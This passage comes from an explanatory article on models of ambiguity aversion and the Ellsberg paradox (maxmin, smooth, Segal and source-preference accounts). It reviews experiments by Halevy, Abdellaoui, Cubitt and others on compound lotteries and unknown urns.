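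If she has to choose, any choice is compatible with her preferences. She may take the known bet for both colours or the unknown bet for both. The model therefore permits the standard pattern without predicting it. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which a person keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every prior. She would then keep whichever bet she already held, known or unknown. The model would predict the standard pattern only if people regarded the known bet as their starting point, and Ellsberg's questions give them no reason to.

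*Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives axioms under which one set of priors represents both Bewley's rule and maxmin. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. On this account, maxmin settles the choices that Bewley's rule leaves open, including those between the urns, where it selects the known one.

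### The kink at equal payoffs

Like someone who follows Ellsberg's 1961 rule, the maxmin person asks more for a bet than she will pay for it. Suppose an asset pays 100 dollars if the ball from the unknown urn is red, and her utility equals the money she receives. If her probabilities of red range from 0.3 to 0.7, she buys the asset only below 30 dollars and sells it only above 70. She does neither at prices in between, which economists call portfolio inertia. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the colours equally likely would buy below 50 dollars and sell above 50.

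The gap arises because the worst prior depends on which colour would pay her more. She gives red a weight of 0.3 if red pays more and 0.7 if black pays more. When both colours pay the same, the prior makes no difference. Her value therefore has a kink at equal payoffs, where the weights change. Ordinary risk aversion with a smooth utility function produces no such kink, so it leaves a person almost neutral towards a very small risk.

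Mukerji and Tallon, in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity* (2003), tried to derive the refusal to trade from Ellsberg's choices without assuming any particular formula. At a price of 50 dollars, a buyer gains 50 if the ball is red and loses 50 if it is black, and a seller has the opposite bet. If the ball came from the known urn, either bet would have an average payoff of zero, so a risk-averse person would like it no better than not trading. If she also has the standard pattern, she likes the same bet on the unknown urn even less, whether she buys or sells. She therefore strictly prefers not to trade at 50 dollars and, if her preferences have no sudden jumps, at prices close to 50.

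This reasoning holds for a trade of a given size, but Mukerji and Tallon claimed that a single range of prices would rule out trades of every size. Higashi, Mukerji and colleagues (2008), in *Comment on Ellsberg’s two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, showed that this doesn't follow, because the range can shrink to zero as the trades get smaller. Their counterexample uses the smooth model, which puts probabilities on the possible mixes.

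They restored the result by adding several axioms, the most important of which they call persistence. Suppose a person gets a sure bonus for accepting a bet on the unknown urn, in which she can win or lose 50 dollars. The maxmin person needs a bonus of 20 dollars to find this as good as the same bet on the known urn. If she can win or lose only 5 dollars, she needs a bonus of 2 dollars, which is still 40 per cent of the stake. Persistence requires that, for some stake, a small enough bonus never makes up for the ambiguity, even if the stake and bonus shrink in proportion towards zero.

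The variational person with the quadratic penalty breaks this condition. If her utility is also linear in money, and 100 dollars again has a utility of 1, she needs 12.50 dollars for the larger bet but only 12.5 cents for the smaller one. For very small trades, she has a single switching price of 50 dollars. So Ellsberg's four choices don't establish that a person will refuse to trade over a range of prices. Observing how she behaves with small stakes can help tell some of the models apart.

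Portfolio inertia alone does not prove ambiguity aversion either. A person who follows rank-dependent utility and gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 would buy the same asset on the *known* urn only below 42 dollars and sell it only above 58. Mukerji and Tallon therefore propose comparing an uncertain asset with one whose payoff depends on a balanced spinner. If the range of prices at which the person does not trade is wider for the uncertain asset and contains the spinner asset's whole range, attitudes to known risks alone cannot explain the difference.

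### Fifty budgets per person

A kink should be visible in experiments where people divide money between uncertain outcomes. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyse choices that David Ahn and colleagues collected from 154 people for a 2014 study. As in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, one of three possible states had a known chance of 1/3, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to 2/3. In each of 50 rounds, subjects divided a budget between three securities, each paying out in a different state. Prices changed from round to round, and the experimenters paid each subject for one round drawn at random.

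A subject could remove the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain securities. She could also reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose one uncertain security is the cheapest and the other the most expensive, and she buys more of the security with the known chance than of either uncertain one. With a single prior, this makes sense only if she thinks the cheapest security has less than a 1/3 chance of paying out. If she does the same after the two uncertain securities swap prices, she must also think the other has less than a 1/3 chance. No single prior can meet both conditions, because the two chances add up to 2/3.

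Dembo and colleagues tested how well each class of models fits a person's 50 choices without assuming a particular utility function. Hardly anyone's choices fit a model exactly, so they calculated how much they would have to shrink the budgets for the choices to fit. A score of 0.9 means a person wastes up to 10 per cent of her budget by the model's standards. The table shows the share of subjects who reach each score.

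| Model | 0.85 or more | 0.9 or more | 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal chances | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Any probabilistically sophisticated model, equal chances | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| α-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Upper limit for models with symmetric sets of priors | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

Ambiguity did not make people less consistent. An ordinary utility function could perfectly explain the choices of only 20 subjects, but the median subject wasted 3.6 per cent of her budget by that standard. In a matching experiment with 168 other people, who knew that each of the three states had a 1/3 chance, the median was 3.2 per cent. The scores for expected utility did not differ significantly between the two experiments either.

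The choices nevertheless showed a clear sign of ambiguity aversion. Allowing several priors improved the fit much more than the usual alternatives to expected utility do when people know the chances. It also improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones who made random errors around a single prior. For 80 of the 154 subjects, the gap between expected utility and the upper limit for multiple priors was larger than the gap between that limit and perfect consistency. Giving the two uncertain states unequal chances barely improved the fit of the single-prior models, which suggests that most subjects treated the two states alike.

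The α-maxmin model explained choices better for 43 per cent of subjects, and a probabilistically sophisticated model did so for 45 per cent, with ties for the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because α-maxmin adds one number to expected utility, while the other class includes every utility function that treats the three states alike. One subject bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain securities in almost every round, as expected from the kink. This person scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under α-maxmin.

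For most people, the aversion was mild. The best-fitting weight on the worse of the two uncertain outcomes was usually between 0.45 and 0.6, with a median just above one half. In the two-colour urn, the same weights would give matching probabilities between 0.4 and 0.55, consistent with the average of about 0.48 in the American panel. But when several weights fitted equally well, Dembo and colleagues recorded the one closest to one half, so their figures may understate how far some people are from neutral.

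### Is the set of priors a free parameter?

An observer can choose the set of priors after seeing a person's choices. If her matching probability is 0.4, he gives her the set from 0.4 to 0.6, and if it is 0.48, the set from 0.48 to 0.52. He has then fitted one parameter to one observation, which does not test the model.

The description of the urn doesn't determine the set either. If the person considered every possible mix, maxmin would give the unknown bets a value of zero, and she would rather bet on a known urn with a single winning ball. The average matching probability of about 0.48 would mean that people consider only mixes between 48 and 52 red balls, which is hard to believe of an urn they know nothing about. The set is therefore better understood as combining beliefs and caution. With α-maxmin, a person can consider every mix and give the worst one a weight of 0.52, but then the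 observer has to choose both the set and the weight.

Nehring (2016) raises a more general doubt. A theorem such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's restates a class of behaviour in a compact form. That form may suggest that a person runs through a list of probabilities and fears the worst, but choices alone can't establish that she thinks anything like this.

When one person makes many choices, the same set has to fit them all, which limits what it can be. If her utility is linear in money and she treats an unknown bet like a known chance of 0.4, maxmin predicts that she will buy the 100-dollar bet only below 40 dollars and sell it only above 60. Dimmock and colleagues found that most people preferred the unknown box when one colour in ten won. No set can explain this preference under maxmin if a person treats all ten colours alike. Her set must then stay the same however the colours are rearranged.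 Because the set is convex, it also includes the average of the rearranged probabilities, which gives each colour a chance of one tenth. The worst chance of winning is therefore never above one tenth, so she can never prefer the unknown box. The α-maxmin and Choquet models allow this preference.

The set is harder to separate from the weight on the worst case. The α-maxmin person with chances from 0.3 to 0.7 and α = 0.6 makes the same choices about a single draw as a maxmin person with chances from 0.46 to 0.54. Dembo and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in their experiment, so they can't tell from a weight close to one half whether a person sees little ambiguity or sees a lot and hardly minds it.

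Bets on many draws can separate the chances a person considers possible from her aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2014), in *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures*, consider an endless series of draws in which the person doesn't care about the order of the draws, though she may prefer to bet on one colour. If each ball is put back, the long-run share of red balls reveals the mix in the urn. A chance of red is relevant if, for every range around it, however narrow, her choices show that she doesn't rule out the long-run share falling in that range. They show that, under mild conditions, making a person more or less averse to ambiguity leaves her relevant chances unchanged.

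In *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry* (2021; journal version 2022), Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues use this setting to provide axioms for both α-maxmin and the smooth model. A researcher can use bets on long-run shares to identify which priors belong in the formula, instead of guessing the set from choices about a single draw.

Suppose the two people who value a single bet on the unknown urn at 0.46 are offered a bet that pays 100 dollars if the long-run share of red is at least 0.4. The maxmin person considers only chances from 0.46 to 0.54, so she values this bet as highly as a sure 100 dollars. The α-maxmin person also considers chances below 0.4, under which she would lose, so she values it at only 0.4. An experimenter could tell them apart without an endless series of draws by offering a bet that the urn holds at least 40 red balls and counting them to settle it.

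## Halevy's four urns: the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery

A maxmin person considers several priors for the unknown urn without assigning probabilities to them. Other models assume that she does assign probabilities to the possible mixes. She might think, for example, that every mix from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely. Economists call a probability distribution over the mixes a second-order prior. It turns a bet on the unknown urn into a two-stage, or compound, lottery. The first stage decides the mix, and the second decides the colour of the ball.

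A second-order prior doesn't explain the standard pattern by itself, because someone who averages over equally likely mixes finds the unknown bet as good as the known one. Reduction means treating a compound lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. The models in this section explain the pattern by assuming that people do not reduce compound lotteries. Experimenters can test this assumption by building a two-stage lottery in which all the chances are known.

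### Segal: rank-dependent utility applied twice

Uzi Segal proposed the first of these models in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion* (1987). In his model, a person uses rank-dependent utility with a single weighting function w, which she applies once at each stage. As the first section showed, such a function can't explain the standard pattern if she applies it only once.

Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. She first values each mix separately, so a mix that gives her a chance p of winning is worth w(p). She then treats these values as the prizes in a lottery over mixes and applies the same formula again. If the possible chances of winning are p₁ < p₂ < … < pₙ, the bet is worth

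w(p₁) + the sum, for i from 2 to n, of [w(pᵢ) − w(pᵢ₋₁)] × w(probability that the chance is at least pᵢ).

Suppose she thinks that the unknown urn is all red with probability a, all black with probability a, and otherwise half and half. The formula then comes down to

w(½) × w(1 − a) + (1 − w(½)) × w(a).

With w(p) = p², a known bet is worth 0.25. If a is ¼, an unknown bet is worth

0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875,

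as much as a known chance of 0.43, so she prefers the known urn.

If a is ½, the urn is certain to hold only one colour, and the value is 0.25 again. The only uncertainty is then about the mix, while in the known urn it is only about the draw, and Segal's person doesn't care at which stage a risk is settled. She dislikes risk at both stages. Segal proved that she prefers the known urn if w is convex (gets steadily steeper) and meets two further conditions. The function p² meets all three. A convex w also makes people averse to known risks, and *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion* concludes that risk and ambiguity are almost identical in this framework.

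### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, keep expected utility at both stages but let the person have a different utility function for each. She values a bet at

the sum, over all mixes, of μ(mix) × φ(expected utility of the bet given that mix),

where μ is her second-order prior and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, she reduces the two stages and maximises subjective expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as it rises, she is averse to ambiguity, because a mix that lowers her chances costs her more than an equally large improvement gains her.

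The function φ combines two utility functions. The person uses u for known chances and v for uncertainty about the mix, and φ(x) = v(u⁻¹(x)). Suppose her u is simply the money she receives, her v is the square root of the money, and she thinks the unknown urn holds either 20 or 80 red balls, with equal probability. A 100-dollar bet on red is worth 20 dollars to her given the first mix and 80 given the second. Averaging the square roots of these sums gives

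½ × 4.47 + ½ × 8.94 = 6.71,

which is the square root of 45. Her certainty equivalent is 45 dollars, against 50 for the known bet.

Klibanoff and colleagues suggest why v might reflect more caution than u. A manager may guess that a particular expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but she knows this guess is less reliable than a stated 20 per cent chance in a lottery, so she acts on it more carefully.

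The model separates what a person believes from how much she dislikes not knowing the mix, whereas the set of priors in maxmin combines the two. An economist can therefore hold the second-order prior fixed and change only φ. If φ(x) = −e^(−kx), a larger k means more ambiguity aversion. With the same two mixes, a bet on red is worth as much as a known 0.46 chance of winning when k is 1, 0.27 when k is 10 and 0.21 when k is 100. As k grows, this value approaches 0.20, the chance of red in the worse mix, which is also the maxmin value.

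### A prior that treats the colours alike

Both models can easily represent colour symmetry with a second-order prior that gives every mix the same weight as its mirror image, so that 20 red balls are as likely as 80. Bets on red and on black then have the same possible chances of winning, with the same probabilities, so any formula that uses only these must value the two bets equally. In the last example, a bet on black is also worth 45 dollars. The standard pattern is possible whether the person believes that all mixes are equally likely or that mixes near 50 red balls are likelier.

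In the smooth model, she can prefer one colour even when both have an average chance of one half. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/6 to an urn with no red balls and 5/6 to one with 60. Red and black each have an average chance of one half, so an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between them. In the smooth model with the same v, a bet on red is worth a known chance of 0.42 and a bet on black 0.48, because only the bet on red might have no chance of winning. She still prefers the known urn for either colour, but in the unknown urn she would rather bet on black than on red.

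### Bradley: chances as things people value

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2015), the philosopher Richard Bradley accepts the smooth model's formula for bets with a single prize but interprets φ differently. He argues that people value chances themselves, not only prizes, so having a lottery ticket that loses is different from having no ticket. Chances have diminishing value for someone, as money does for most people, if an increase in a small chance is worth more to her than the same increase in a large one. On this interpretation, φ measures how much she values each chance.

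Bradley's example is an urn with one red ball and two others, which may be two black, two yellow or one of each. A bet on red always has a 1/3 chance of winning. A bet on black has a chance of 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the mix. Suppose she thinks the three mixes equally likely, and let U be the value of a chance. She prefers red if

U(1/3) − U(0) > U(2/3) − U(1/3).

By the same reasoning, she prefers "black or yellow", which has a certain chance of 2/3, to "red or yellow" if

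U(2/3) − U(1/3) > U(1) − U(2/3).

Both conditions hold if chances have diminishing value, so she makes Ellsberg's usual choices while maximising expected utility over chances. She doesn't violate the sure-thing principle either, because it applies only where two bets have the same outcome, and for her, winning nothing after a 1/3 chance of winning is a different outcome from winning nothing after no chance. Bradley's solution keeps Savage's theory but drops the assumption that a chance of a prize is worth the prize's value multiplied by the chance.

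Bradley offers two arguments for this interpretation. People who disliked missing information as such should avoid the unknown urn as much for losses as for gains, whereas people who value chances may value chances of losing money differently from chances of winning it. Aversion is weaker for losses in the experiments from the third section. But the smooth model can also fit this with a different φ for losses, so the evidence favours his reading only slightly.

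His other argument concerns bets on the mix itself. The smooth model assumes that people maximise expected utility on such bets. The economist Larry Epstein objected in 2010 that someone who knows as little about the mix as Ellsberg's subjects knew about the colour should show the same pattern when betting on the mix. In Bradley's version of the objection, a ball drawn from a second three-colour urn decides the mix. Bradley replies that a bet on the mix doesn't put the person's chances at stake, so she has no reason to be averse. This reply isn't convincing for his own example, because a bet on the mix is also a bet on the ball from the second urn, and she knows no more about that urn than people know about Ellsberg's.

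### Four urns of ten balls

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested these models with four urns of ten balls each. The known urn held five red and five black balls, and subjects knew nothing about the mix in the unknown urn. The other two were compound lotteries with known chances. In the eleven-ticket urn, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, decided the number of red balls. The two-ticket urn used only tickets 0 and 10, so all its balls were the same colour. A bet on either colour from the known urn or either compound urn has an overall chance of one half, so a person who reduces compound lotteries values bets on these three urns equally.

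The table shows the matching probability (the equivalent known chance) for a bet on each of these urns. In the smooth model, u is again equal to money and v(x) = √x.

| Urn | Smooth model | Segal's model, w(p) = p² | Maxmin in its original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eleven-ticket | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Two-ticket | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the two-ticket urn, the smooth model averages √0 and √1, which gives 0.5, the square root of 0.25. For the eleven-ticket urn, it averages the square roots of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which gives 0.646, the square root of 0.42. A person in Segal's model values the eleven-ticket urn at 0.168, which is w(0.41). The two-ticket urn has risk only at the first stage, so she values it the same as the known urn.

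Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that people follow expected utility when they know the chances. A maxmin person therefore values a compound lottery with known chances the same as the equivalent one-stage lottery, however much she dislikes the unknown urn.

The smooth model's predictions in the table depend on the extra assumption that v applies to numbered tickets with known chances. Klibanoff and colleagues use v for a person's own uncertainty about the mix, and they have no particular reason to apply it to the tickets. If it doesn't apply, their model also predicts 0.50 for all three urns.

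In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, Halevy and Feltkamp (2005) suggest why people might treat known and unknown mixes alike. Many choices outside the laboratory are bundles of related bets. Suppose a person had to bet on the same colour for two draws from an urn, putting the ball back in between. With the known urn, she would win both bets with probability 0.25 and lose both with probability 0.25. With the two-ticket urn, each of these probabilities would be 0.5. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer the known urn. If people carry this sensible habit over to bets on a single draw, they will rank the urns as the smooth model does in the table.

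### The experiment and the near-empty cell

Halevy recruited 104 people at the University of British Columbia. Each picked a colour for each urn and could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn. Before any draw, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then chose a random offer between 0 and 2 dollars. Subjects who had asked for less than the offer received the offer, and the others kept their bet. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore only lose by naming a price other than the bet's true value. Halevy paid for all four urns instead of one chosen at random, which avoids some problems with random incentive systems.

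In a second experiment, 38 other students could win 20 dollars per urn. They practised the pricing method on a two-dollar coin and a pen, drew beads from real pouches, and saw the urns in different orders. The table shows the average prices in Canadian dollars.

| Prize | Known | Two-ticket | Eleven-ticket | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| $20 | 8.37 | 7.74 | 7.25 | 6.66 |

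Halevy counted participants as ambiguity neutral if they named the same price for the known and unknown urns, and as reducing compound lotteries if they named the same price for all three urns with known chances. The results below combine both experiments.

| | Reduced | Did not reduce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Not neutral | 1 | 113 | 114 |
| Total | 23 | 119 | 142 |

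If the two attitudes were unrelated, only four or five people would have been both neutral to ambiguity and able to reduce compound lotteries. Almost no one reduced compound lotteries with known odds but disliked the unknown urn, which is the pattern the original maxmin model predicts. Halevy concluded that failing to reduce compound lotteries underlies the Ellsberg paradox.

The table probably makes the link look stronger than it is, because it requires prices to match exactly. A careless subject who named slightly too high a price for the known urn would appear both non-neutral and unable to reduce, whatever her preferences. Of the 22 people who passed both tests, 17 named half the prize for every urn. Some may have calculated the average payout, while others may have just picked the middle of the scale. The link was still statistically significant in both experiments when Halevy left these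 17 out.

### Two kinds of aversion

The smooth model and Segal's model describe different ways of failing to reduce a two-stage lottery, and they predict different prices for the two-ticket urn. Halevy therefore sorted subjects by their prices for the three urns with known chances. Smooth types were those whose prices steadily fell or steadily rose from the known urn to the eleven-ticket urn to the two-ticket urn. Segal types were those who named the same price for the known and two-ticket urns but a different one for the eleven-ticket urn.

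| Type | $2 prize | $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 20 | 5 |
| Maxmin | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 42 | 16 |
| Segal | 41 | 17 |

The groups are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The prices of 47 people fit neither pattern, and Halevy assigned them to the closer one based on the gap between their prices for the known and two-ticket urns. If people named three different prices at random, a third of them would still produce one of the two orders that define a smooth type.

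Halevy did not use the price of the unknown urn to sort people, so it can serve as a test. People who dislike the unknown urn should pay more for the two-ticket urn than for the eleven-ticket urn in Segal's model, and less in the smooth model. The correlation between two price differences, unknown minus known and two-ticket minus eleven-ticket, should therefore be negative for Segal types and positive for smooth types. With the 2-dollar prize, it was −0.62 among Segal types and 0.45 among smooth types. With the 20-dollar prize, it was −0.77 and 0.59, respectively.

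The correlations have the right signs, but sorting the subjects would produce some correlation anyway. If the prices of the known, unknown and eleven-ticket urns were independent random numbers with the same spread, the correlation among people who price the two-ticket urn the same as the known urn would be −0.5. This is because the known urn's price raises one difference and lowers the other. The correlations among Segal types are stronger than this, so the model probably explains part of the pattern, but less than it first appears to.

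The results are nevertheless hard to explain with a single model for everyone. Across all subjects, the correlation was close to zero, as it would be if two groups of similar size had opposite attitudes to the two-ticket urn.

### How strong is the link?

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated the comparison in Paris with 115 students, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. The final urns held two balls and the prize was 50 euros. A volunteer filled the unknown urn by blindly drawing two balls from a bag of twelve, and each student chose a winning colour. The students chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, and the researchers paid them for one choice drawn at random.

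| | Reduced | Did not reduce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| Not neutral | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 17 | 98 | 115 |

Ambiguity neutrality and the reduction of compound lotteries are still clearly linked, but more than half of the ambiguity-neutral students failed to reduce them, compared with 6 of Halevy's 28 ambiguity-neutral subjects. Of the 17 students who did reduce them, 4 were averse to ambiguity, and all 4 were among the 11 engineers in that group. Although the numbers are small, these students show that someone can handle compound lotteries correctly and still prefer the known urn.

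Some neutral students may have failed to reduce because they answered carelessly. A student counted as neutral if she gave the known and unknown urns the same value, but she counted as reducing only if she gave the known urn and three compound lotteries the same value. A slip was therefore more likely to make a student fail the test for reduction than the test for neutrality. The researchers had added one of the three lotteries because it resembled the way they filled the unknown urn. They report similar conclusions when they leave it out, but the test for reduction then still requires two matches, one more than the test for neutrality.

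Independent random errors in two measures usually make them look less closely related than they are. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed ways to correct for such errors, using repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology with real payments. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the corrections substantially changed the results. The link between ambiguity aversion and aversion to compound lotteries may therefore be closer than uncorrected answers suggest.

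Even if the two attitudes were very closely linked, a minority, like the four engineers, could dislike only one kind of bet. Such a link also would not establish that the two attitudes are the same.

In a separate experiment with 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also found that aversion to compound lotteries grew with the chance of winning. On average, the students valued compound lotteries 0.36 euros less than the equivalent one-stage lottery when the overall chance of winning was 1/12, 1.20 euros less when it was 1/2, and 2.23 euros less when it was 11/12. The third section described the same tendency for ambiguity, where people often prefer the unknown urn when winning is unlikely and avoid it when winning is likely.

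### Larger and smaller unknown urns

Varying the number of balls in the unknown urn is another way to tell the models apart. An urn with one ball must be all red or all black, like the two-ticket urn. The more balls an urn holds, the more possible mixes lie between these extremes. The table uses the same functions as before and assumes that the person thinks every mix is equally likely. For maxmin, it assumes that the person considers every possible mix.

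| Balls in the unknown urn | Possible mixes | Smooth model | Segal's model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0 |

Someone who fits the smooth model prefers larger urns. Under maxmin, the size doesn't matter, because the worst mix has no winning balls in an urn of any size. It doesn't matter under α-maxmin either, because the best mix always has only winning balls. Someone who fits Segal's model likes the one-ball urn best.

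Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, reanalysed an earlier experiment on urn size by Emel Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues and ran a new one. People tended to prefer larger unknown urns to smaller ones, but not to an urn with only one ball. Aydogan and colleagues explain this by combining attitudes to ambiguity and to complexity. A larger urn is less ambiguous by the smooth model's measure but more complex, because it has more possible mixes. The one-ball urn is therefore both the most ambiguous and the simplest.

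The preference for larger urns is evidence against models that look only at the best and worst mixes, at least if people consider every mix. The exception for the one-ball urn is evidence against the smooth model on its own. Segal's model can fit both if the person has a different second-order prior, such as the belief that a coin toss decided the colour of each ball. Mixes near one half then become much more likely as the urn grows, and her matching probability is 0.50 for one ball, 0.43 for two and 0.47 for a hundred. So the exception doesn't prove that people dislike complexity.

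### Two unknowns are better than one

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019), in *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, tested the smooth model against α-maxmin without compound lotteries with known chances. In their main comparison, 97 students at Tilburg University valued bets on a deck of five black and five red cards. Either one or four of the black cards would be spades and the rest clubs, and either one or four of the red cards would be hearts and the rest diamonds. Balls from a bag would determine these numbers, each marked 1 or 4, but the students didn't know how many there were of each.

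One bet paid 20 euros on a spade and another paid 20 euros on a heart. A mixed bet paid 20 euros on either suit, but only if a die also came up even. When separate draws from the bag decided the numbers of spades and hearts, the chances of winning were as follows.

| Spades, hearts | Bet on spades | Bet on hearts | Mixed bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1, 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
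| 4, 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4, 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All three bets have the same best and worst chances of winning, so someone with α-maxmin preferences is indifferent between them. An ambiguity-averse person with smooth preferences prefers the mixed bet because it spreads her uncertainty over two separate unknowns. If she thinks the four decks are equally likely and her φ is the square-root function, she values a single-suit bet the same as a known 0.225 chance of winning, and the mixed bet the same as a known 0.237 chance.

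In a control condition, one ball decided the number of both spades and hearts, so the deck had either one of each or four of each. The mixed bet then offers no such protection, and both models predict indifference. If students liked or disliked the die for some other reason, that should affect their choices in the control condition too.

Cubitt and colleagues used two other bets to classify 31 students as ambiguity averse, 50 as neutral and 16 as seeking. With separate draws, the averse students valued the mixed bet 1.06 euros above the single-suit bets on average. In the control condition, the difference was only 0.12 euros and not statistically significant. With separate draws, 21 of the 31 preferred the mixed bet, as the smooth model predicts, and only 3 showed the indifference that α-maxmin predicts.

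This is good evidence that ambiguity-averse people care about more than the best and worst cases, but the smooth model did not fit everyone. Of the 31 ambiguity-averse students, 7 preferred the single-suit bets. Only 26 of the 50 ambiguity-neutral students were indifferent between the mixed and single-suit bets, although both models predict that all of them would be. Too few students were ambiguity-seeking to show a clear pattern.

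### A shared preference or a shared difficulty?

Halevy's result has two interpretations. People may dislike uncertainty about their chances, whether or not they know how likely each chance is. Or they may pay less for bets on the unknown urn and for compound lotteries because they find both hard to evaluate. If the second interpretation is right, ambiguity aversion looks more like a mistake, since anyone can work out that the eleven-ticket urn gives an even chance.

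Halevy's average prices fit the second interpretation. They are highest for the known urn, followed by the two-ticket urn, the eleven-ticket urn and the unknown urn, and Halevy notes that this could also be the order from the simplest-seeming bet to the least simple. Difficulty could also explain the Segal types, because the even chance is easy to see with two tickets but takes some calculation with eleven.

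Cubitt and colleagues repeated their experiment with 86 other students, who saw that the bag held equal numbers of 1s and 4s, so every bet was a compound lottery with known chances. On the two bets that identified attitudes to ambiguity in the original experiment, 20 students still behaved as though they were ambiguity-averse and 16 as though they were ambiguity-seeking. Some of the behaviour that looks like an attitude to ambiguity in such experiments therefore also occurs when there is no ambiguity.

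Difficulty explains other results poorly. With the 2-dollar prize, Halevy's smooth types asked an average of 0.79 dollars for the two-ticket urn and 0.96 dollars for the eleven-ticket urn, although the two-ticket urn is simpler. But with the 20-dollar prize, their average prices for these two urns were almost equal. Cubitt and colleagues' mixed bet provides better evidence against difficulty as the explanation. It is harder to evaluate than a bet on one suit, because it involves an extra suit and a die. Ambiguity-averse students in the original experiment still preferred it, mainly when it protected them against a second unknown. In the repetition with known chances, the preference for the mixed bet was no longer stronger with separate draws than in the control condition. The comparison is imperfect, because the repetition took place later with different students, but it suggests that the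 wish to hedge is at least partly a response to missing information.

In Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment, engineering students were no more likely than other students to reduce compound lotteries, with 15 per cent of each group doing so. Only 20 per cent of the engineers were ambiguity neutral, compared with 37.5 per cent of the others. We would expect the engineers to do better if the difficulty of the calculation were the only obstacle. They can presumably multiply two probabilities, so many of them either didn't think to do so or didn't want their choices to follow the result.

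Teaching people to reduce compound lotteries is a more direct test of whether their choices come from an inability to do the calculation. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a later experiment by Halevy in which 20 to 30 per cent of subjects were still not ambiguity neutral after learning how to do it. Inability can't explain these subjects' choices. It may well explain the choices of many others, though some of them may simply have gone along with the lesson.

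## Bets on temperatures and stock prices: disliking a source of uncertainty

Some people can reduce compound lotteries and still prefer the known urn. One explanation is that they give each colour a probability of one half in both urns, but like an even chance less when it comes from the unknown urn. Economists call this source preference. A source of uncertainty is a group of events that depend on the same mechanism, such as draws from one urn or temperatures in one city. Keynes raised the idea earlier, when he asked whether we should prefer one of two equal probabilities because it is based on more information.

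Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that being unsure of the chance of winning doesn't make the payout of a one-prize bet more variable, so the unknown bet isn't riskier in the ordinary sense. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a bet with a known 0.5 chance of winning has a variance of 0.25. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the variance is 0.16 in either case, and the difference between the two cases adds 0.09, which again gives 0.25. Whelan suggests that people may wrongly perceive the unknown bet as riskier.

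### San Francisco and Istanbul

In 1995 the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky looked for source preference in bets on the weather. They asked people in the San Francisco Bay Area to value four bets, each with a 100-dollar prize. Two were on whether the temperature in San Francisco a week later would be above or below 60 degrees Fahrenheit, and two were on the same question for Istanbul. *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn* (Chew, Miao and Zhong, 2023) reports that people valued even the lower-valued San Francisco bet more than the higher-valued Istanbul bet.

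Beliefs about the weather can't explain this if a person values equally likely bets equally. One of the two San Francisco bets must have a probability of at most one half, and one of the two Istanbul bets a probability of at least one half, so the lower-valued San Francisco bet can't be worth more than the higher-valued Istanbul bet. This argument holds even if she finds one side of either bet more likely than the other, unlike the argument from a single strict preference between the urns.

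But a set of priors can explain the result. Whelan thinks the participants probably knew more about local weather and so considered a narrower range of probabilities for it. If a maxmin person's probabilities for "above 60 degrees" run from 0.45 to 0.55 in San Francisco and from 0.3 to 0.7 in Istanbul, she values each San Francisco bet at 0.45 and each Istanbul bet at 0.3.

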